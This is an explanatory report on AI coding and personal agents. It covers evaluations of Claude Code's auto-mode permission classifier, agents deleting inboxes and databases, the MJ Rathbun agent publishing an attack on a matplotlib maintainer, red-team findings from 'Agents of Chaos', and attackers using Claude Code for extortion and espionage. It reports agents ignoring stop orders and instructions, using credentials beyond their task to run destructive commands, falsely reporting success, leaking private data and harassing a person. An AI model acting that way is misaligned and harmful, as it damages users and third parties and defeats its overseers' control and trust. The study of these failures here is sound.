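The first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), found a much worse result. It gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or limits of the job were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval, 74% to 87%). Even counting only the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

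Ji and colleagues say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But people also make ambiguous requests in real work, such as "clean up old branches" or "cancel my job". A single miss rate for auto mode therefore means little unless we know how precisely its users word their requests. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so the 81% may not describe the current version.

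In October 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks designed to lead an agent to cause harm (*Shall We Approve?*). Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran with no approval system. With auto mode, the agent also completed fewer tasks safely, 44% instead of 57%, partly because it declined or paused more often.

This is a modest benefit, but the researchers used models from other companies as both the agent and the classifier, so their result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well it works with Anthropic's models. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, which may account for some of the difference. When Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier with a system that tries each command in an isolated copy of the project and then judges the effects, harm in Claude Code fell to 10%. Neither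 evaluation measured how a person would have done on the same tasks, so they don't refute Anthropic's claim that the classifier does better than a typical user.

Prompt injection is a harder test, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. Anthropic's August announcement cited an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which no prompt injection attack succeeded against auto mode. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported successful attacks later that month, in very small samples.

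The programmer Simon Willison (*Simon Willison's Weblog*, 2026) accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that it would still miss 11% of the planted commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He favoured a different protection, giving agents no access to data or tools that could do harm.

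### From option to default

Auto mode began as a preview for customers on Anthropic's Team plan and became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. On 14 August it became the default on the individual and Team plans, except where a user or administrator had already fixed the setting. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan and customers who used Claude through cloud companies still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

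By autumn that exception was gone. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, confirms this and lists exceptions. Sessions that other programs start without a person present still begin in manual mode, as do sessions in the configuration for HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

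Anthropic kept changing the checks as it extended them. By August the classifier could detect whether code was going to a public or a private destination, and Anthropic had listed sending data outside the organisation among the actions the classifier should never approve. According to Anthropic's changelog, from 30 October users could approve a blocked action from the list of recent blocks only if they could read the action in full. Since 6 November, in some setups where Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code has asked the user or refused the action instead of falling back on a classifier built into the program.

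Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when a change to live systems could do serious damage. That advice may work better now than it did under the old default, because someone who reviews ten commands in a week is less likely to approve them without reading than someone who faces 150 in a session. But users have to recognise in advance which work is dangerous. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so a user who misjudges the danger may not notice for some time. Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, accepts that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

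Two of the other engineers Vorwerck interviewed make an exception for work that reaches other people. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all coding but personally checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's code before the review goes out. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

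## Coding agents that deleted their users' data

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose software builds apps from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the incident drew wide attention on the social network X and forced Replit to update its agent. Three more losses became widely known in 2026. In each, the user had given an instruction that would have prevented the damage if the agent had followed it.

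### An inbox, February 2026

On 23 February Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, had been deleting her email. It had worked as intended when she first tried it on a small "toy" inbox, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. On her real inbox it deleted and archived hundreds of messages, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) described screenshots of her ordering it to stop by instant message while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes. Her post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

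Yue's two safeguards, her instruction to "confirm before acting" and her orders to stop, were messages that worked only if the model obeyed them. A permission prompt is more reliable because the harness enforces it. Working through a full inbox also produces a much longer conversation than working through a small test inbox, so her instruction may have been lost when the harness summarised the older part of the conversation. That would explain why the real run went wrong after a successful trial.

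IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards wrote "I violated it" and promised that it wouldn't happen again. The agent could break that promise just as it broke the original instruction.

The best time to prevent this loss was when Yue connected the account. Gmail can let a program read mail but not delete it, and an agent with that access could still have listed messages for her to delete. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages for 30 days, so hers were probably recoverable.

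### A database, April 2026

Two months later, a coding agent did more serious damage to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X on 25 April, the day after the loss.

The agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token that Railway would accept, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion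 took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands that the user hasn't requested. Crane calls this a confession. A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong, but Crane confirms that the rule matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. The quoted rule covers Git, the program that records a project's history, and doesn't mention storage volumes, though a person would surely have understood that it applied to them too.

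The agent was overeager, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. It behaved much like the agent in Anthropic's log that lost access during a task and started looking for other credentials. But it also made an honest mistake about what the volume contained.

Crane and Railway describe the token differently. Crane says that he created it only to add and remove web domains, that Railway never warned him it could also delete storage, and that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project. He concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which kind to choose. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes a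 statement in which Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that carried full permissions.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Railway's narrower tokens limit where a token works, but Crane wanted limits on what a token can do, which Railway offered only for other companies' apps. A token for managing customer-facing domains would presumably have to work in the live environment, so even a narrower Railway token might have been able to delete the live database.

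Railway stored the backups that customers could see in the same volume as the data, so they seemed to be lost too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. But Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Railway had restored the data by Sunday 26 April, about 30 minutes after Cooper and Crane got in touch, according to Leib.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

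Railway's delete command was the most dependable place to stop this loss. People who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind, but Railway deleted the volume at once when a program sent the same request through the API. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told that customer that the 48-hour window didn't cover API deletions and pointed to a warning in the documentation. Within a week of the PocketOS loss, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it announced the change to customers on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026).

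### A project folder, September 2026

In September, Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a programmer's working files. The programmer had asked it to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data, TechRadar reported. The instructions were to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone.

Ten of the repairs went smoothly. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild an old test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location on the computer. These pointed to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and deleted the files there. In just over 100 seconds it removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

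The clean-up also destroyed the project's Git history. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. The agent reported the damage itself, in a message that began "Craig — stop and read this."

This was almost purely an honest mistake, because the agent was trying to clear a test copy, as the job required. It could have avoided the loss by checking the folder for junctions first, since Windows can remove a junction without touching the files it points to. The programmer could have set up a firmer safeguard before the job began by running the agent under an account with no permission to change the live files. Windows would then have blocked the deletions.

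A permission prompt would probably have helped less, because a command to clear out a test folder looks harmless to a tired user. A classifier like the one in auto mode may also label the command harmless, since it isn't given the results of earlier commands and so might have no information about the junctions.

### Who should have prevented the losses

Reddit users mostly blamed the programmer for the September loss. The discussion drew more than 1,400 responses in five days, according to TechRadar, and the forum's summary bot reported a consensus that the loss was "a major skill issue". People argued that anyone with that many files should have kept a copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

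The critics had a point, because a remote copy would have reduced the damage to a lost afternoon. Similar criticism applies to PocketOS. Crane relied on backups stored alongside the data, although Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume would delete them. He also left a powerful token on a machine where an agent was working, without knowing what the token could do.

Crane replies that he had done what the industry recommends. He was paying for a top model, had written explicit safety rules, and was using a tool whose maker advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He thinks rules in a prompt are only advice, and the systems an agent acts on have to enforce the limits. He wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. He also wants tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from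 the data, and published recovery times.

The other two losses support Crane's point about prompts. Yue told her agent to confirm before acting, and the September programmer told Claude Code to leave the originals alone. Neither instruction prevented the loss, although the agents failed for different reasons. The confirmation Crane proposes might work if hosts required it only for rare, drastic actions, but people who receive many such requests would soon approve them without reading, as Claude Code's users did. A delay before deletion is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment.

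Speed is another reason not to leave prevention to the user. Yue was watching her agent and still couldn't stop it in time, and nobody was likely to step in during the nine seconds at PocketOS. Railway said, "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." That may overstate human caution, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A script written by a person could also have followed those 614 junctions just as quickly. But unlike a script, an agent chooses such commands itself and runs them without the user having thought about them.

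The argument that users should know better also gets weaker as agents reach more people. Abdelwahab acknowledges that many of Railway's customers now build software through an agent and vary much more in experience than the engineers Railway was designed for. Programmers learn early to keep a remote copy, but someone who has never written code may not know they need one. IBTimes UK reported that several people made a similar point about Yue, saying that if this could happen to a senior director at Meta, less technical users would be in more trouble.

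It is reasonable to expect users to keep a separate copy of any data they can't do without. But a host can close a dangerous gap in its API for all its customers within days, so it makes little sense to expect each customer to find the gap. The rental firms could do little about the backups or the API, because they hadn't chosen the agent or the host.

Leib asked Crane whether the episode had changed his mind about AI. Crane said he would still use it every day, but added, "I thought we were protected."

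### How often agents do serious damage

Famous accidents are a poor guide to how often accidents happen, because sessions in which nothing goes wrong get little publicity. The most useful figures come from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined records of ordinary work, including uneventful sessions. The study collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. About 28% came from SWE-chat, the collection of published logs described earlier, and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents.

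A language model, GPT-5.4, searched each session for moments when the programmer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled the negative consequences of each episode.

| Cost | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08% |
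| Only the programmer's effort or trust | 90.50% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.44% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% |
| Impossible to tell from the log | 0.91% |

The 0.07% amounts to 11 episodes, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. At that rate, a million sessions would include about 500 cases of damage that was hard to undo. With only 11 cases, though, the true rate for sessions like these could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,700. The labels are also uncertain, because the model's severity labels matched those of human experts in only 64% of test cases.

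In most of the 11 cases, an agent did something it had no authority to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted work the programmer hadn't yet saved to it. Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

Some of the worst losses are probably missing from the logs. Tang and colleagues could find a failure only if the programmer mentioned it in the conversation, so they would miss a deleted file that someone restored without comment. SpecStory saves its logs inside the project folder, so an agent that deleted the folder could delete the log too. Programmers also chose to make these logs public, and a company that had just lost its live database might prefer not to.

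The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which made up 38% of episodes. For agents that work in the terminal, such as Claude Code, the share was 49%. Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but broken instructions and false reports of success made up a growing share of them.

Tang and colleagues warn against concluding from the 90.50% that agents are safe. In the few episodes where the log shows the problem being resolved, 91% of the fixes came after the programmer objected, and only 3% came from the agent correcting itself without prompting. Much of the damage may therefore have stayed small because someone was checking. Checking catches a faulty edit before it causes trouble, but it comes too late to save a deleted volume.

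### What public complaints can show

Public complaints cover a wider range of failures than these logs do. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They read an initial set of posts themselves, then used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed. They ended up with 23 categories of "delegation failure", meaning that an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. A language model then sorted the whole collection and found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure.

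The largest category of reported failures, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. The second largest, at 13.0%, was agents that ignored an explicit instruction. Work outside the task made up 7.5%, and taking a consequential step without asking made up 4.2%. The categories describe how an agent behaved, not what it destroyed, so they can't be used to count deleted databases.

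The Reddit posts also don't show how often users meet each failure. About 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but that isn't the share of tasks that failed. To test this, Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users, each of whom judged five categories. The failures reported most on Reddit weren't the ones these users had experienced most. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet it made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit. People seem to post about failures that surprise or harm them, such as losing a database.

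The users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Of the 17 people who were asked about agents bypassing security controls, five said it had happened to them, but it may have happened to others without their knowing. Complaints can therefore exaggerate dramatic failures and miss harmful ones that nobody notices.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs looked more narrowly for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share. They collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026. A language model discarded most of them as irrelevant, and a stronger model scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

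The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore can't easily explain the whole rise. But more people were also using agents, and OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a greater tendency to misbehave from wider use or changes in what people report. To do so, they would need to know how many sessions took place without an incident.

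An incident could count as "scheming" if the agent acted against its user's wishes, even if it hid nothing. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the lowest qualifying score. The list includes Yue's case, in which the agent deleted messages from her inbox in plain view. In one of the more damaging cases, Claude Code deleted a live system that held two and a half years of student submissions. In another, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions could explain such losses at least as well as a hidden goal.

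Posts on X can be exaggerated or faked, and a model scored these mainly from screenshots. But many companies wouldn't let their staff post about such an accident. The study shows that such incidents happen outside laboratories, but not how likely any one user is to experience one.

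## An agent's published attack on a matplotlib volunteer

In February 2026 an agent harmed someone who had not chosen to use one, unlike most of the people who lost files and databases in those accidents. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. When he turned down a code change an agent had proposed, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The fullest account is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts written as the story unfolded.

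### A program that keeps an agent running

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program that deleted Summer Yue's email. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025, and it became popular at the end of January. Anyone can install it for free on their own computer or a rented one. It connects a model of the user's choice to files, commands and messaging apps, so the user can text the agent as they would a colleague.

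*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that let an OpenClaw agent act when nobody has written to it. The "heartbeat" prompts the model, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. Scheduled tasks start the agent at set times, for example to send a news summary at seven every morning.

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality, instructions and memory in text files, and adds the main ones to the conversation at every turn. The personality is in a file called SOUL.md. The agent can edit these files, and the standard version of SOUL.md contains an invitation to do this, so the agent's instructions can change without the user editing them.

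Many OpenClaw agents joined Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for agents. It had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in January, according to Shapira and colleagues. But its posts are poor evidence of what agents do on their own. Joining required only an unverified X account, and Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity. For a time, an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

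### Why matplotlib wanted a human

Outsiders who want to change an open-source project send a pull request, a proposed change that one of the project's maintainers accepts or rejects. An agent can write one in minutes, but a maintainer still has to read it, test it and reply. Volunteers do much of this reviewing for matplotlib, which people download about 130 million times a month. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* describes the volunteers as facing a "tidal wave" of AI-generated code. At first people pasted in code from chatbots. In the weeks before the attack, Shambaugh began to see agents submitting code by themselves.

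Matplotlib had responded by requiring all new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change. It also kept some easy tasks for beginners. The project's *Contributing guide* tries to reassure people who wonder whether they have anything to offer, and a small, well-explained task gives them somewhere to start.

The agent chose one of these tasks. Shambaugh had found a way to make some of matplotlib's code slightly faster, measured the gain and written up the solution. He says this took longer than making the change himself would have. He considers that effort wasted if an agent does the task, because the purpose was to teach a person who might stay with the project.

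### From pull request to attack

On 10 February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a pull request for the task. MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, describes a script the agent wrote that replaced all 52 uses of a function across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated checks failed almost immediately because the replacement handled some kinds of data differently. The post attributes the failure to the agent's "blind replacement". The pull request's description, by crabby-rathbun (2026), limits the change to "specific safe occurrences".

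Shambaugh saw from the agent's website that it ran on OpenClaw. He closed the pull request with a short note saying the task was for human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog (Willison, 2026).

The post, about 1,100 words long, was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had looked through Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib and argued that he was a hypocrite because he too had submitted changes to make the code faster. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It had also searched the web for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

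The agent later apologised on the pull request and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

In the attack, the agent complained that Shambaugh had judged the author and not the code. But after further discussion, the maintainers decided the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they would have rejected the same code from a person.

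About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its post without his account or the full discussion. He was better placed to respond than most people because he already knew the author was an agent, so he didn't fear a violent stranger, and because he had time to publish his own account the same day. He worries more about people with something to hide, and about employers who ask a chatbot to assess a job applicant and get the accusations back as fact.

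### The invented quotations

A second AI system soon added false information to the story. The technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, so he guessed that someone at Ars Technica had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up when it couldn't open the page.

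Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the error "especially distressing" because the site had warned about such risks for years. He said a review of recent work had found no other cases.

Shambaugh sees the correction as a sign that accountability still works when readers know who is responsible. The reporter apologised by name, the editor took responsibility for the site, and readers left more than 1,300 comments under the site's statement, but nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent, MJ Rathbun.

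### What the user said

The agent's user left it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh published in part, they described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. They had also told it to set its own reminders to look for projects and respond to comments, and to blog often so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages.

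They supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on a pull request, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't told it to attack Shambaugh and hadn't read the post before it went online. Between these two denials, they wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is almost certainly missing a "not". When the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

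These arrangements protected the user quite well but did nothing to protect the people the agent wrote about. The agent worked on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it had none of the user's personal data to leak. The user also switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

The user shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the user also deleted its virtual machine, which removed most of the evidence that could have confirmed their account.

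### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives rough odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without direction | 75% | It worked day and night, and produced research and long posts faster than a person could | Only the user's word rules out an instruction |
| The user ordered or approved the post | 20% | The user could message the agent throughout, waited days to come forward and stayed anonymous | The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't suit a troll |
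| A person wrote it and there was no agent | 5% | Many supposed agents on Moltbook were people | The text has the usual marks of AI writing, unlike the user's own statement |

The best evidence against the last explanation is the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours after it started. No single person is likely to have kept that up by hand. But the activity doesn't show which of the first two explanations is right, because a private message such as "write something about this guy" would have left no trace on GitHub.

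The user's statement is also weak evidence, because they had good reason to play down their part. But someone inventing an innocent story would probably have left out "you respond, dont ask me", which makes them look careless. That carelessness fits the first explanation, and Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems about right.

If the agent did act alone, its personality file, SOUL.md, may have encouraged the attack. The user's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. Shambaugh thinks the user probably wrote some of these lines, because they contain human-looking spelling mistakes. He thinks the agent may have added others. The user said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

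The file makes a combative reply more likely, but it contains no instruction to attack anyone personally. Its one firm rule begins "Don't be an asshole", and the agent broke it. Shambaugh points out that the file has none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training. A fairly ordinary description of an opinionated programmer may have been enough to produce the attack.

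The attack therefore looks most like an overeager action. The user wanted the agent to submit code, reply to maintainers and blog about its work. When a maintainer rejected its code, it used the blog to attack him, which by the user's account nobody had authorised. Some readers of Shambaugh's blog doubted that account. One thought the attack was too different from the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was role-playing as the agent. The tone was indeed sharply different from that of the agent's self-critical post about the failed checks. But that post was about the agent's own mistake, while the attack followed a rejection, so the change needn't mean that a person had stepped in.

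Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference to the public whether the agent acted alone or on its user's orders, because an agent that attacks people is dangerous either way. But it does matter for prevention. If the user ordered the attack, the user is the person to stop. If the agent acted alone, requiring the user to approve each post could have prevented the attack, provided the user read the post first.

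### Agents of Chaos

In the same month, Shapira and colleagues studied OpenClaw agents in a setting where they could see who had told an agent to do what. They set up six agents on separate virtual machines and gave them email and access to Discord, a chat service. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

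The agents showed surprisingly little initiative. They rarely used heartbeats or scheduled tasks to pursue a goal, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their users had told them to act autonomously. Faults in OpenClaw's scheduling may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade. This is some evidence that OpenClaw agents don't commonly start fights by themselves. However, MJ Rathbun's user had explicitly told it to schedule its own work and had discouraged it from asking questions.

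Even people watching an agent could misjudge how independently it was acting. Two agents once seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their user panicked and shut one down. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. When a researcher later told two agents to keep answering each other, the exchange went on for at least nine days.

Two of the experiments resemble the matplotlib case. In one, an agent called Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. When one of them objected, Ash apologised and offered to remove that person's name. The researcher kept demanding more until Ash had deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Ash had the opposite fault to MJ Rathbun, conceding far too much to someone who complained.

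In the other, a researcher posed as Ash's user and told it a made-up story that a man called Haman Harasha was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and only an unrelated suspension stopped it from posting on Moltbook too. To pose as the user, the researcher had done little more than change a display name. Ash had detected this trick in a channel where it already knew the impostor, but in a new private chat it accepted the name as proof of identity. Shambaugh's three explanations don't include an outsider talking an agent into an attack. This would have been easy to try, but there is no sign that it happened to MJ Rathbun.

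The agents also gave away private information. One refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, then shared the full text of an email that contained it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. When asked to keep a secret, Ash wiped its email program and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the online mailbox.

Some attacks failed. One agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and another decoded a hidden message, recognised it as an attack and declined to pass it on to other agents. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, and one successful attack was enough to show one, so their results don't show how often agents fail in these ways in ordinary use. They had also given the agents very broad permissions. But MJ Rathbun's user seems to have given that agent nearly as much freedom, and it harmed someone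 who was only doing routine maintenance.

### Other communities

Wikipedia's editors had a similar dispute with an agent named Tom, which had written and edited articles on subjects such as constitutional AI. According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, Tom published several angry posts on its own blog after the editors banned it. In one, it complained that they had "interrogated" it "about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its subjects. The ban kept Tom from replying on Wikipedia's discussion page, but the editors had no power over its blog. Matplotlib's maintainers likewise had no power over what the agent published elsewhere after they closed its pull request.

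People can also resent a bot that behaves politely. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They didn't ask the members for consent, and their instructions allowed the model to make up a personal background. The forum's moderators, quoted by Willison, objected that there was no need "to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". The university replied that the project had produced important insights and its risks were minimal.

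MJ Rathbun's user also described their project as an experiment, and in both cases the unwitting participants were volunteers or members of the public. Unlike this user, a university at least has an office that can receive complaints.

### The rules projects have written

On 23 February, less than two weeks after the attack, developers of the operating system NuttX began voting on whether to copy matplotlib's AI policy word for word. One developer suggested softer wording, so that maintainers could ban people who submitted low-value automated work without shutting out useful agents. A small project called Amsterdam added a rule that all participation must "remain human-directed and accountable", in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*.

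Other projects' policies differ mainly in how much they let an agent do:

- NumPy's *AI Policy* bars agents from submitting pull requests autonomously. A person must check the code and submit it, and must not use AI to talk to the developers, except for translation or correcting grammar.
- silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's and also forbids AI on tasks marked as easy, because their value lies in what a person learns by doing them.
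- The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bans contributions by agents altogether, apart from the organisation's own automated routines, and gives maintainers a standard reply to send.
- webpack's *AI Usage Policy* allows any tool, but the contributor must review everything before asking others to look at it and is fully accountable for the result.

There is little evidence on how well these rules work. Matplotlib's rule didn't deter MJ Rathbun, though it let Shambaugh close the pull request without reviewing the code. The Carpentries' standard reply should save time in the same way. A quick refusal helps volunteers who are short of time, even if the number of submissions doesn't fall.

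Enforcing the rule is harder. Shambaugh could apply the rule because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent, and a user could avoid this by removing that information. Requiring a person to submit the code may not help much either. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and someone who approves commands without reading them could also submit an agent's code without reading it.

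webpack's approach avoids the problem of detecting agents, since it holds a person responsible whichever tool wrote the code. But the project has to know who that person is. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* imagines agents writing articles or sitting exams for actuaries, and expects that the profession would soon identify and discipline the people behind them. Actuaries have to pass years of exams to join, whereas anyone with a GitHub account can send code to matplotlib. The maintainers could block MJ Rathbun's account, but its user could open another one the same day.

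## Attackers who used Claude Code to break into organisations

MJ Rathbun's user said they never told the agent to attack anyone, but other people deliberately use agents to cause harm. Permission prompts don't prevent this, because the user will approve the harmful action. A classifier that checks what the user has authorised has the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code to break into organisations. Only Anthropic, which could see the requests, and the targeted organisations could have stopped the attacks.

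### Extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes the first case. A criminal stole data and threatened to release it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions and government bodies. The stolen data included patient information, bank details and social security numbers. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic says some were higher.

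The criminal gave Claude Code standing instructions on preferred methods and a false explanation of what the work was for. Claude Code looked for vulnerable organisations, helped break into their networks and sorted what it took. It also decided which data to steal and, after studying a victim's finances, how much to demand.

Anthropic didn't estimate how much of the work Claude did or describe any errors it made. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, but in November Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". Both statements could be true if the criminal directed each stage and Claude carried it out.

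Anthropic didn't explain how it first noticed the campaign. It banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added a second detection method and shared technical details with partners. These steps could help prevent later attacks, but the criminal already had the data.

### Espionage

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

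It estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work of carrying out the attacks. People chose the targets. They also decided when Claude could move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether it could use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

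The attackers made a few important decisions, each based on a written summary, and left the individual commands to the agent. This is more like reviewing a plan than answering Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. Claude also reported successes that weren't real, a problem many programmers would recognise. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

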